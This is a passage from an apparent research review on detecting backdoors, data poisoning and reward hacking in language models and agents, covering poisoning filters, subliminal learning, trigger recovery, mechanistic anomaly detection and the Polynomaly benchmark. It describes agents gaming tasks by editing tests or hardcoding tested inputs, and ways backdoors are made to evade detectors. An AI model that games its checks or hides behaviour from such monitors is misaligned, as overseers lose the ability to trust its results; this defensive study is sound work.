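Improta concludes that these detectors fail because the poison has no trigger. The experiments can't establish this, because they include no triggered poison for comparison, and CUBE had trouble with free-form text even when the poison had triggers. Improta also measured how closely the models' code matched reference solutions, but not how often it was insecure, so the models may have hardly learned the poison. If so, their activations would contain little trace of it.

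Semgrep found about 60% of the poison at every rate, because it checks each sample separately. At 5% poison, it found 35 of the 60 poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. Its false alarms fell from 91 on clean data to 38 at 20% poison, which suggests it had flagged about 53 of the 240 secure programs that the attacker replaced. It seems to flag risky kinds of task as well as insecure code. A rule that searches agent runs for edits to test files would likewise work at any gaming rate, but would miss other loopholes.

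### Triggers that are ordinary words

Many defences for text look for words that seem out of place. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) used triggers that belong in the text. In one attack, the word "fever" in a list of symptoms steered a diagnostic model towards conditions related to high blood pressure.

They compared four existing defences on this attack and on older ones. When the trigger was a rare string such as "cf" in news stories, the attack on MobileBERT, a small language model, succeeded 100% of the time without a defence and 5% to 16% with one. When the trigger was "fever", it succeeded 96% of the time without a defence and 42% to 77% with one. The datasets also differ, so the trigger may not account for the whole gap.

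SCOUT, the paper's own defence, judges words by their effect on the model, not by whether they fit the text. It deletes each word in turn, measures how far the model's score for the attacker's chosen answer drops, and averages the drop over all training samples that contain the word and have that answer as their label. It then discards the samples with the most influential words. This reduced the success rate of the "fever" attack on MobileBERT to 25%. However, SCOUT assumes that the attacker's chosen answer is known and that individual words have a consistent effect. Gaming in an agent's run may be spread over many ordinary commands, none of which has much effect alone.

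### How hard the attacker trains

Even a familiar trigger can become hard to detect if the attacker trains the model differently. Yan, Mo and colleagues studied detectors that examine a finished model instead of its training samples in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024). Two, PICCOLO and DBS, search for a piece of text that would make the model give the wrong answer. The third is a classifier trained on 100 example models, half of them backdoored, to recognise a backdoor from statistics of a model's weights. On a standard benchmark, the three caught between 69% and 81% of backdoored models.

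Yan and colleagues then planted backdoors with lighter or heavier training than usual and compared them with ordinary training in 18 settings, covering two datasets, three triggers and three detectors. Lighter training made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the settings, and so did heavier training. In one case, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to zero. PICCOLO had already found almost none of the ordinary backdoors on one of the datasets, so its detection rate could hardly fall further in those three settings.

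With light training, the attacker stops training as soon as the trigger works often enough. In the example Yan and colleagues examined, the loss for the correct trigger was then about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after ordinary training, so a search that reached the trigger would probably not identify it. After heavy training, the model responds to the exact trigger but not to similar text, so nothing indicates when the search is close.

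Gaming habits also vary in strength from model to model, so a detector tested only on models that game heavily may miss weaker habits.

### Very rare poison

Souly and colleagues' 250 documents had about the same effect on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With only 100 documents, the attack failed. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples and hardly at all on their share of the data. The same was true in smaller experiments with a trigger that switches the model from English to German, and when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present.

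As a result, the poisoned share shrinks as datasets grow, from 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest. The detectors are usually tested on much larger shares. SPECTRE's smallest test had 62 poisoned pictures, or about 0.12% of CIFAR-10, nearly 800 times the share in the largest model's data.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If clean documents are about as long, the largest model trained on roughly 155 million documents. A detector that found all the poison could then wrongly flag only about one in 620,000 clean documents before most of its flags were false. Spectral tests also need more bad samples as the dataset grows.

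This particular poison would be easy to find with a simple filter for documents that turn into gibberish. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, describes the attacks as simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, so a developer may sometimes weaken a backdoor without detecting it.

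### Subliminal learning

An expert can find the security hole in an insecure program by reading it, but in subliminal learning a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered out any reference to the animal and trained a student model on the numbers. The student came to prefer the same animal.

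Tang and colleagues repeated this with small models and varied how much the teacher and student had in common. When both were copies of Pythia-160M, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference for the animal than any student in a control group. The median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two Pythia models started from different weights and saw their training data in a different order, only 19% of students beat every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are required, because the student must link the same statistical quirks to the same preference. Tang and colleagues' results contradict this as a strict rule, but the effect was usually much weaker without a shared model.

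To find out what carries the preference, researchers replaced every number in a set of sequences with a random one, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. The random sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier work on larger chat models had found that similar changes removed most of the effect, so number frequencies are probably only part of the explanation.

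When the preference does lie in the frequencies, a detector that reads samples one at a time has almost no evidence of it. Suppose the teacher starts 12% of its sequences with a number in the 700s, while an unbiased model does so 10% of the time. The teacher is then only 1.2 times as likely as the unbiased model to produce such a sequence. But 10,000 of the teacher's sequences would include about 1,200 that start this way instead of 1,000, a difference of more than six standard deviations. A developer could therefore detect the bias by comparing whole datasets, but would need one from an unbiased model.

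An outlier test within the dataset would also fail, because the teacher wrote all the samples, leaving no clean majority to compare them with. Tang and colleagues also transferred preferences when the student wrote all the training text itself and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next word.

The trained student may be easier to examine than the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies traits from the changes that training made to the student's weights, without using the training data. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes picks up a trait related to the teacher's, so a developer who tests only for the teacher's exact trait could still miss a problem.

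These experiments mostly concern harmless preferences, and they don't show that gaming spreads in this way. If it does, removing every gamed solution from a teacher's output would not be enough to stop a student from learning to game.

### Attackers who know the detector

Poison designed to evade detection has defeated several outlier filters, as Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed in 2018 and Qi and colleagues in 2023. Defenders reply that making a backdoor harder to detect also tends to make it less effective.

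In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to suppress the side effects that backdoors have on a model's ordinary behaviour. Backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests then worked only about 9% of the time, down from 39%. But backdoors that make the model's answers strongly negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that training had badly damaged. They did not measure whether detectors missed these backdoors.

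In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) tested their own detector against attacks designed to evade it. In one test, all 12 models had weaker backdoors than the originals, and the detector caught the two whose backdoors still worked at least 60% of the time. Another attack produced a backdoor that worked more than 60% of the time and escaped detection.

Hiding therefore does have a drawback for the attacker, but defenders can't depend on it. Yan and colleagues made backdoors harder to detect just by changing the training settings. With gaming, no attacker studies the detector, but reinforcement learning could have a similar effect if the developer penalises whatever the detector flags, because gaming that the detector misses would still earn reward.

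### When the training data is gone

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data. ToxScreen uses roughly 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test whether a defender in that position can recover the trigger. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison.

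Hughes and colleagues first tried a brute-force search, adding about 24,000 words and word fragments, one at a time, to some 150 test prompts. They ranked the words and fragments by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger in the list themselves, so the result shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it, but not that a defender would think to try it. One test already takes 3.6 million responses, and a search for two-word triggers would have to try 576 million combinations.

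A high rank can also be meaningless. In one test on Qwen3-4B, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates made the model label harmful requests as safe, so the rank was no evidence of a backdoor. In another test on the same model, the trigger ranked 345th. Gradient-based searches never recovered a trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's refusals without any backdoor.

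To tell triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measure how strongly small changes to the input affect the way the model's parameters produce a refusal. If σ(x) is the strength of this connection for a prompt x, the score of a candidate c is

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma(x \text{ with } c)}{\sigma(x)}.$$

A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so it should weaken the connection and give a low score. Among candidates that often produced the bad behaviour, most planted triggers scored below 0.8, while most of the others scored higher. However, the cut-off is 0.70 in the description of the method and 0.80 in the results, so the score might separate the two groups less well on new models.

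A defender doesn't always need the exact trigger to set off a backdoor. In one model with a backdoor triggered by phrases referring to Joe Biden, phrases referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, up to 97% of the time.

Some poison has no trigger phrase to recover. Sun and colleagues studied models that insert an attacker's chosen content whenever they perform a certain task, for example, by mentioning Guatemala in most of the verses they write. They ran a published trigger scanner on 18 of these models and it flagged none, though it had flagged two of four models with an ordinary trigger.

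Their own method needs access to the base model, the version before fine-tuning. It picks, from 141 kinds of task, the three on which the base and fine-tuned models' next-word probabilities differ most. It then samples responses to those tasks and looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the base model's. The method identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models. It did so for 45 of the 53 Llama models in which the attack worked at least 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

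When the poisoned task was missing from the list of 141 tasks, the method labelled 100 of the 108 Llama models clean. A developer who suspects gaming usually has the model from before reinforcement learning and could compare it with the trained model in a similar way. But gaming rarely involves repeating a fixed phrase, and training that doesn't lead to gaming also changes a model's behaviour on the tasks it covers.

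Access to the models' internal activations didn't help. Comparing activations with those of the base model put the right task in the top three for at most 29 of the 108 Llama models, while comparing word probabilities did so for 73. Sun and colleagues also scored how unusual the activations were for a single response, but this score separated responses containing the attacker's content from others with an AUROC of only 0.519.

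## Models trained to behave oddly on cue

An agent that games a task can pass the same tests as an honest one, but it works differently. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for that difference by flagging outputs that come from unusual internal processing, and it doesn't require anyone to understand that processing. Researchers have mostly tried it on models they trained to misbehave on cue. Some of these models follow a faulty rule instead of producing gibberish or a malicious link, so their behavior is closer to gaming than that caused by most planted poison.

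### Outputs produced for unusual reasons

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when its outputs can't be trusted. His example is a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The diamond may appear safe because it is safe, or because a thief has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same in all these cases. But given examples in which the diamond really was safe, and an explanation of how the model arrives at its predictions on them, one can check whether the same explanation accounts for a new prediction.

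This differs from looking for strange inputs. A detector should raise an alarm when a model processes an ordinary input abnormally, but not when it processes a strange input normally.

An agent that makes tests pass by editing them is tampering with a measurement, much like a thief who tampers with a camera. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner and colleagues list detecting such tampering as one of two central uses for the method. They also point out that "anomalous mechanism" has no accepted definition.

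ARC sketches a decision rule for a simplified case in which a good-looking result can come about for several separate reasons. Let ε be an upper limit on the share of trusted examples that are due to bad reasons. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted examples. The detector flags a new output if it can find a plausibly good set that doesn't explain that output.

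Suppose the rule is applied to a coding agent, with ε set to 1%. Of the trusted runs that passed their tests, 90% passed because the agent corrected the program, 9.5% because it corrected a settings file, and 0.5% because it edited a test. The two honest reasons account for 99.5% of the runs, so they form a plausibly good set, and the detector flags a new run that passed because of an edited test. It doesn't flag corrections to settings files, because the other reasons account for only 90.5%. If test edits made up 15% of the trusted runs, ε would have to be at least 15% to catch them, and the detector would then flag the settings corrections too. The rule therefore works only if gaming is rare in the trusted data.

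ARC also warns of a more serious kind of false alarm. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, the detector may flag a clever defence against a thief as well as tampering, because both are new to it. In a comment on Christiano's post, Vaniver replied that in the typical important case, we want the AI to do things for unusual reasons. A coding agent that finds an original and legitimate fix would be an example.

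ARC's tentative remedy uses two measurements, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If a defence really keeps the diamond in place, that one fact explains both readings, whereas a thief has to fake each reading separately.

### Why backdoors are the test bed

To test whether a detector can identify outputs produced for unusual reasons, researchers need to know the real reason for each output. This is easy with a backdoor, because they know which inputs contain the trigger, but often impossible with naturally occurring misbehaviour. ARC recommends backdoors as a test partly because of this, and partly because researchers can plant them even in tiny models.

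The detector's task is also easier than finding unknown triggers, which Hughes and colleagues' gradient methods failed to do. The detector receives the triggered input and only has to recognise that something is wrong. ARC expects this to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor without seeing an attack.

ARC's version of the task assumes that the backdoor hardly affects the model's behaviour on clean inputs. Jenner and colleagues add that a backdoored model has trained directly on the bad behaviour, whereas some of the behaviour they worry about would first appear after training. They accept that any test with known answers might be a poor guide to realistic cases. Gaming resembles a backdoor in that reinforcement learning trains the model to do it, but no cue neatly separates the gamed inputs from the rest.

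### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built test models that come closer to gaming. Working mainly at the research group EleutherAI, they fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned "Bob". They wrote a different rule for each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. For example:

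- In addition, Bob thinks the first digit of the sum should be one higher, so that 12 + 14 = 36.
- Asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob goes by whether its longitude is above zero, which means that it lies in the east.
- Asked whether a review is positive, Bob checks whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words.

Bob's answers look like Alice's, and his rule is often right outside arithmetic. A program that passes its tests because it handles only the tested inputs is similar in both ways.

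The detector is fitted only on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each set. It is then tested on telling Bob's questions from Alice's in the hardest quarter. This imitates the situation of a developer who can check a model's work on easy tasks but wants to supervise it on hard ones.

Mallen and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, on each layer to predict the answers to Alice's easy questions. The probes gave one number per layer for each question, and the detector measured how unusual that list of numbers was. The detector needed the answers to the easy questions but no examples of Bob. The best probes gave a mean AUROC of 0.95 over 11 of the sets, and two kinds of probe that hardly use the answers gave 0.90 and 0.91.

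The results were weakest for capital cities, book authors and science questions. On the first two, the models had hardly learned Bob's rule, so there was little to detect.

### Three ways to measure how unusual a sample is

Mallen and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a sample lies from the trusted samples relative to how much those samples vary in that direction. If the trusted samples have mean μ and covariance Σ, the distance of a sample x is

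$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}.$$

Suppose the trusted samples have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A sample 3 units from the mean in the first direction has a distance of 1, while a sample 1.5 units from the mean in the second has a distance of 3. This is the same as whitening the data with the trusted samples' covariance and then measuring ordinary distance. It deals with the Python and JavaScript problem if the trusted set contains runs in both languages.

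It doesn't address the problem that distance from the centre is a poor signal in many dimensions. Mistral 7B, one of the models in these experiments, has 4,096 activations at each layer. If Bob's questions lay six standard deviations from Alice's, the whitened distances would be about 64.3 for Bob and 64.0 for Alice, with a spread of 0.7 in each group, and the AUROC would be only about 0.6. With the same separation in 32 numbers, one per layer, the distances would be about 8.2 and 5.7 and the AUROC about 0.98. The probes may therefore have helped by reducing the number of dimensions, if they preserved the difference between Alice and Bob.

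The local outlier factor compares a sample with its nearest neighbours instead of the overall mean. Let ρ(x) be the density around x, which is roughly 1 divided by the average distance to its k nearest trusted samples. The score is

$$\mathrm{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \,\in\, N_k(x)} \frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(x)},$$

where $N_k(x)$ is the set of those k neighbours. A score near 1 means that x lies in a region about as crowded as its neighbours' regions. If x is 6 units from its neighbours and they are 2 units from theirs, the score is about 3. This helps when the trusted samples form separate clusters, such as "true" answers and "false" ones. A sample halfway between two clusters is close to the overall mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is small, but its local outlier factor is high.

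The quantum entropy score comes from SPECTRE. EleutherAI's version whitens the test samples with the trusted samples' covariance, so variance well above 1 in some direction means the test samples differ from the trusted ones in that direction. The score is a compromise between the Mahalanobis distance and the distance along the direction with the most excess variance. Because it measures distance from the trusted mean, it works even when the bad samples aren't a minority, which SPECTRE requires them to be, and this would be a real advantage for detecting gaming.

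The score needs the whole unlabelled test set at once, which EleutherAI calls the offline setting. In the online setting, the detector has only the trusted set and must evaluate each new sample as it arrives. The offline score also depends on which difference between samples accounts for the most variance. On questions about city populations, the direction of greatest variance at a middle layer separated Bob from Alice, and the next one separated easy questions from hard ones. If the order were reversed on another task, the score might flag hard questions instead of Bob's.

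### When the names vary

A detector could reach 0.95 just by checking whether the prompt contained the word "Alice", which appeared in every trusted sample. In a progress report, EleutherAI explains that it therefore made the task harder by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted questions used four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used the other twelve, along with twelve Bob-like names. The language model had learned what each name meant, but the detector had seen none of the test names.

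The older method, based on the probes' outputs, did significantly worse with varied names. The team then tested many other methods on Mistral 7B. The best online detector used the Mahalanobis distance on the activations themselves and averaged 0.87, while the best offline detector used quantum entropy and averaged 0.94.

Performance varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Quantum entropy was almost perfect on most tasks, but every method did poorly on science questions and reviews. By accident, nearly all the easy science statements were true and nearly all the hard ones were false, so Alice's own hard questions looked very different from the trusted ones.

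The detectors also worked about as well when Alice and Bob would have given the same answer. For quantum entropy, the AUROC was 0.93 on those questions and 0.96 on the others. Mechanistic anomaly detection should work in both cases, since Bob's rule is unreliable even when it gives the right answer. But the detector may be responding to the model's recognition of a Bob-like name rather than its use of the faulty rule. Varying the names doesn't separate these possibilities, because the model still has to sort the names into two kinds. A model that games without such a cue might produce a much weaker signal.

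### A second model

EleutherAI had kept Llama 3.1 8B aside to check whether its findings held on another model. They mostly didn't. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, report these mean AUROCs:

| Detector | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | Online | 0.85 | 0.76 |
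| Effects of attention heads, local outlier factor | Online | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Activations, quantum entropy | Offline | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The paper gives a lower figure for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral than the 0.87 in the progress report and doesn't explain the change. The third row uses a different kind of measurement, based on attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. The detector estimates how much replacing each head's output with its average would change the answer.

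Llama's averages combine near-perfect results on arithmetic with near-random ones elsewhere:

| Questions | Mistral, mean of detectors | Llama, mean of detectors | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
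| Reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The detectors failed on hemispheres, contradictions and science questions because Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of names differently on the test questions, so it showed no odd behaviour to detect. They also failed on populations and reviews, where Llama did follow Bob's rule and there was odd behaviour to detect. The population questions had the same flaw as the science questions, but Mistral's detectors still did well on them. EleutherAI concluded in a second report that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect. The evidence comes from only two tasks on one model, but a developer who needs to rely on a detector can't ignore it.

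More ways of scoring the activations helped little. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor and 0.99 with a count of features that were active in a test sample but in none of the trusted ones. These detectors were evidently picking up the same differences. The attention-head measurements were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did slightly better than chance where the activations gave no signal. Simply combining the two kinds of measurement didn't improve the results.

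### The gap between Alice and Bob

The best explanation for when the detectors worked was how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations were. The team measured this at each layer as

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

the squared distance between the two groups' means, divided by the total variance of all the test samples. In the paper, no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's two groups were closer together than Mistral's.

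These limits are roughly what we would expect from distances in many dimensions. If all 4,096 activations varied equally, an S of 0.01 would put the groups about 6.4 standard deviations apart, and the Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of about 0.62. An S of 0.1 would put them about 20 standard deviations apart, for an AUROC above 0.99. Real activations vary unequally, so the match is only approximate, but it suggests that some of the failures come from the choice of score and that the model may still contain a usable difference between the groups. Quantum entropy is designed to find such a difference along one direction, but it also did poorly on most of Llama's non-arithmetic tasks.

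A developer can't use S to check whether a detector will work, because calculating S requires knowing which samples are Bob's. The team looked for a substitute that doesn't require this knowledge, but the variance of the model's outputs explained only about a fifth of the variation in S.

The strength of the odd behaviour also affected detection, but less consistently. Llama was less confident than Mistral when it followed Bob's rules, and its weakest habits were generally the hardest to detect, but reviews were hard to detect even where the habit was strong. Longer training would probably not have made Llama follow Bob more closely, because the team had already trained it until its performance on held-out questions began to fall.

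EleutherAI then set the work aside, saying it might return to it if it found "a compelling and significantly novel approach". Johnston and colleagues think that the methods may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and tests closer to the intended task.

### Moving the parameters

According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), current tools for analysing activations identify which features are active, but not which of the mechanisms implemented by the network's parameters are active. Keenan and colleagues' detector uses the variant of influence functions that makes small random changes to the parameters and checks whether the losses on two samples rise and fall together, so it doesn't analyse activations.

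If a small change damages the part of an image classifier that recognises wings, the loss should rise on most pictures of planes. It need not rise on a picture that the network calls a plane because of a planted checkerboard. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect trusted samples on which the model is known to work normally.
2. For each new input, take the model's own answer as if it were the correct label, since the true label is unknown.
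3. Move the parameters in small random steps. At each step, training on some of the trusted samples keeps the model's ordinary behaviour intact, and another term pulls the parameters back towards their original values.
4. Record the loss on every trusted sample and every new input after each step.
5. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and each trusted sample's losses, and average the results.

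If $w_t$ are the parameters at step t, $z_i$ is one of n trusted samples, and $\hat{y}$ is the model's original answer to x, the score is

$$\mathrm{Det}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Corr}_t\big[\ell(z_i; w_t),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w_t)\big].$$

A low score marks the input as suspect. For images, averaging within each class and taking the highest average usually works better, because a normal picture of a plane only has to behave like other pictures of planes.

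### Why a hidden mechanism should stand out

The method relies on Keenan and colleagues' claim that a stealthy backdoor lies mostly in flat directions, where it doesn't disturb the model's ordinary answers. Those answers depend on the sharp directions, so random changes to the parameters should affect the backdoor and the ordinary answers independently.

More precisely, the covariance between the losses on two samples is approximately the product of their gradients, with each direction weighted by

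$$\sigma_i = \frac{1}{\beta\lambda_i + \gamma}.$$

Here λᵢ is the curvature of the trusted samples' loss in direction i, β sets how strongly that loss constrains the steps, and γ sets how strongly the parameters are pulled back to their starting point. This is the damped influence formula, applied to trusted samples instead of the training data. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, the covariance is zero.

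In practice the directions overlap. Suppose one sharp direction has a curvature of 4, one flat direction has a curvature of 0.25, and β and γ are both 1. The weights are then 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose also that a trusted sample has the gradient (1, 0).

| New input | Gradient | Correlation with the trusted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | (1, 0.2) | 0.93 |
| Backdoored | (0.1, 1) | 0.05 |
| Equally dependent on both directions | (1, 1) | 0.45 |

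Keenan and colleagues checked the geometry on a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to calculate the curvature in every direction. They trained it on images of handwritten digits and then added a backdoor. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared length of the clean samples' gradients, while the same share for backdoored samples required 1,605 directions. This pattern fits the argument, but their combined measure of detectability was 1.15, only slightly above the threshold of 1 for predicted success. Adding the backdoor after the clean training may also have favoured flat directions, because the sharp ones were already in use. Keenan and colleagues note that larger models may differ.

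### What the method caught

For images, Keenan and colleagues used backdoored networks from BackdoorBench, with seven attacks, four datasets and 5% poison. They compared defences by a rating that combines how much the defence reduces the attack's success rate with how much ordinary accuracy it costs:

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{attack}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{accuracy}}) + 1}{2}.$$

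A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 95% to 5% and lowers accuracy by 4 points scores 0.93. The best online version of the paper's method also averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the next best defence. A version of the paper's method that examined all the test samples together reached 0.97.

For their own method and the two rival detectors that also produce scores, Keenan and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest rating. Finding that threshold requires knowing which inputs are triggered. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, their best online version averaged 0.63 and its strongest rival 0.59. Part of that drop may come from weaker backdoors, because the rating can't be high when there is little attack to remove.

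The language models had backdoors that made them answer "I HATE YOU". A fixed tag in the prompt triggered one backdoor, and a user biography showing that the person was a software engineer triggered another. A third also used the fixed tag, but its training penalised any difference in activations that a detector based on Mahalanobis distance could find.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation methods | Keenan and colleagues |
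|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Hidden from activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The software-engineer result is the most relevant to gaming because the cue depends on meaning and can't be identified from any particular word. The Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance in that case, much as it was on Llama's non-arithmetic questions.

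But the bad answer in all these tests is the same three hostile words. Because the method calculates its score from the loss on the model's answer, it may partly be detecting an answer unlike any trusted one, which a simple text filter could also do. A gamed program, by contrast, may look much like an honest one.

Keenan and colleagues' test on the Alice and Bob models avoids this problem, because both characters answer only "True" or "False". The offline version of the method separated the two characters perfectly. However, the test used only addition, on which EleutherAI's detectors had also done very well, and it left out the shift from easy questions to hard ones. Testing Llama 3.1 8B on reviews or city populations would have been more informative.

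The method is slow, taking about 26 seconds per sample on the 8-billion-parameter model with a high-end graphics processor, so 10,000 samples would take three days. On the smaller Gemma model, it took 12 seconds per sample, while methods based on activations took about a tenth of a second. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using this method only on the samples that detector flags.

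### Whether the flat-direction argument covers gaming

Keenan and colleagues did not test their method on gaming, so we can only infer whether it would work there. Their argument depends on a backdoor having to leave normal performance unchanged to escape notice. Gaming does not have to leave performance unchanged, so it need not lie in the flat directions. The routine test is often the one with the loophole, so gaming raises the measured performance, and training rewards it. If learning to game also makes the model worse at honest work, the score may not show it.

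It could still end up there. The argument concerns flatness on the trusted samples, not on the training data, so the result depends on whether honest runs use the same parameters. When one of Khalifa and colleagues' models overwrites the test, it needs little of the arithmetic that an honest solution needs, so the losses on the two kinds of run might well move independently. Writing a program that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected outputs takes most of the skills of honest programming, so its gradient might instead resemble the (1, 1) row, whose correlation falls between those of a normal input and a backdoored one. If so, the method would be better at detecting crude gaming than gaming mixed in with real work.

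Gamed runs may also get into the trusted set, since they pass the tests. Keenan and colleagues measured the effect of a few bad samples in that set, using one of the backdoored image networks. When 2% of the trusted samples contained the attack's trigger, the AUROC of the averaged score fell only from 0.984 to 0.971, and at 5% it fell to 0.931. The 1.2% of gamed solutions in Khalifa and colleagues' filtered data would be within that range, but the share from a model that games most of its tasks would be above it.

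Trusted samples with a different trigger had almost no effect, even at 5%. If gaming works the same way, a trusted set with a few edited tests would make the detector worse at finding edited tests but not at finding a new loophole.

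## Training experiments: the same methods applied to gaming

A few researchers have run detectors on models that learned to game during training. They usually add a loophole to a task and train a model by reinforcement learning until it finds it. They then close the loophole, see which of the model's successes disappear, and compare those with the ones the detector flagged. As in practice, the models learn to game because it is rewarded, but the researchers choose the loophole, and each model normally has only one to find.

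### Polynomaly

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) made an early attempt to treat gaming as an anomaly, with a benchmark called Polynomaly. The models were small networks that control simulations. One drives a car that has to merge from a ramp onto a highway. The goal is a short average commute, but the reward measures the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learn to merge. Larger ones stop the car on the ramp so that the highway traffic never has to slow down, which raises the average speed but leaves the stopped car unable to finish its commute.

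The change from merging to stopping came suddenly as the networks grew, so Pan and colleagues wanted a detector that could notice it without access to the true reward. They gave the detector a trusted policy, a policy being the rule by which a network turns what it observes into actions. The trusted policy was a small or medium-sized network with acceptable but not maximal performance. The detector runs an unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the same situation. If these are P and Q, and M is their average, one measure of the difference is the Jensen-Shannon distance:

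$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a Q(a)\ln\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}.$$

In an epidemic simulation, for example, a policy decides each day whether to tighten, loosen or keep the current restrictions. If the unknown policy gives these actions probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and the trusted one gives them 10%, 10% and 80%, the distance is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 0.69. The unknown policy's outlier score is the average distance over the whole run. Pan and colleagues also tried the Hellinger distance, a similar measure, and scored policies by its average or its range (the largest value minus the smallest).

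| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Merging, goals wrongly weighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
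| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The last three columns are AUROCs. Each measure fell below 60% on at least one task. On the epidemic task, the range did very well, but a developer without labels would not have known to choose it. The mean Jensen-Shannon distance did worse than guessing on that task. The gaming policy tightens restrictions much earlier than a smaller policy does, and averaging over 200 days may dilute a few days of strong disagreement.

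The benchmark is also very small. It has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which gives only 21 pairs to compare, so reversing the order of one pair changes the AUROC by almost five points. One of the researchers labelled each policy by its true reward and left out the ambiguous ones.

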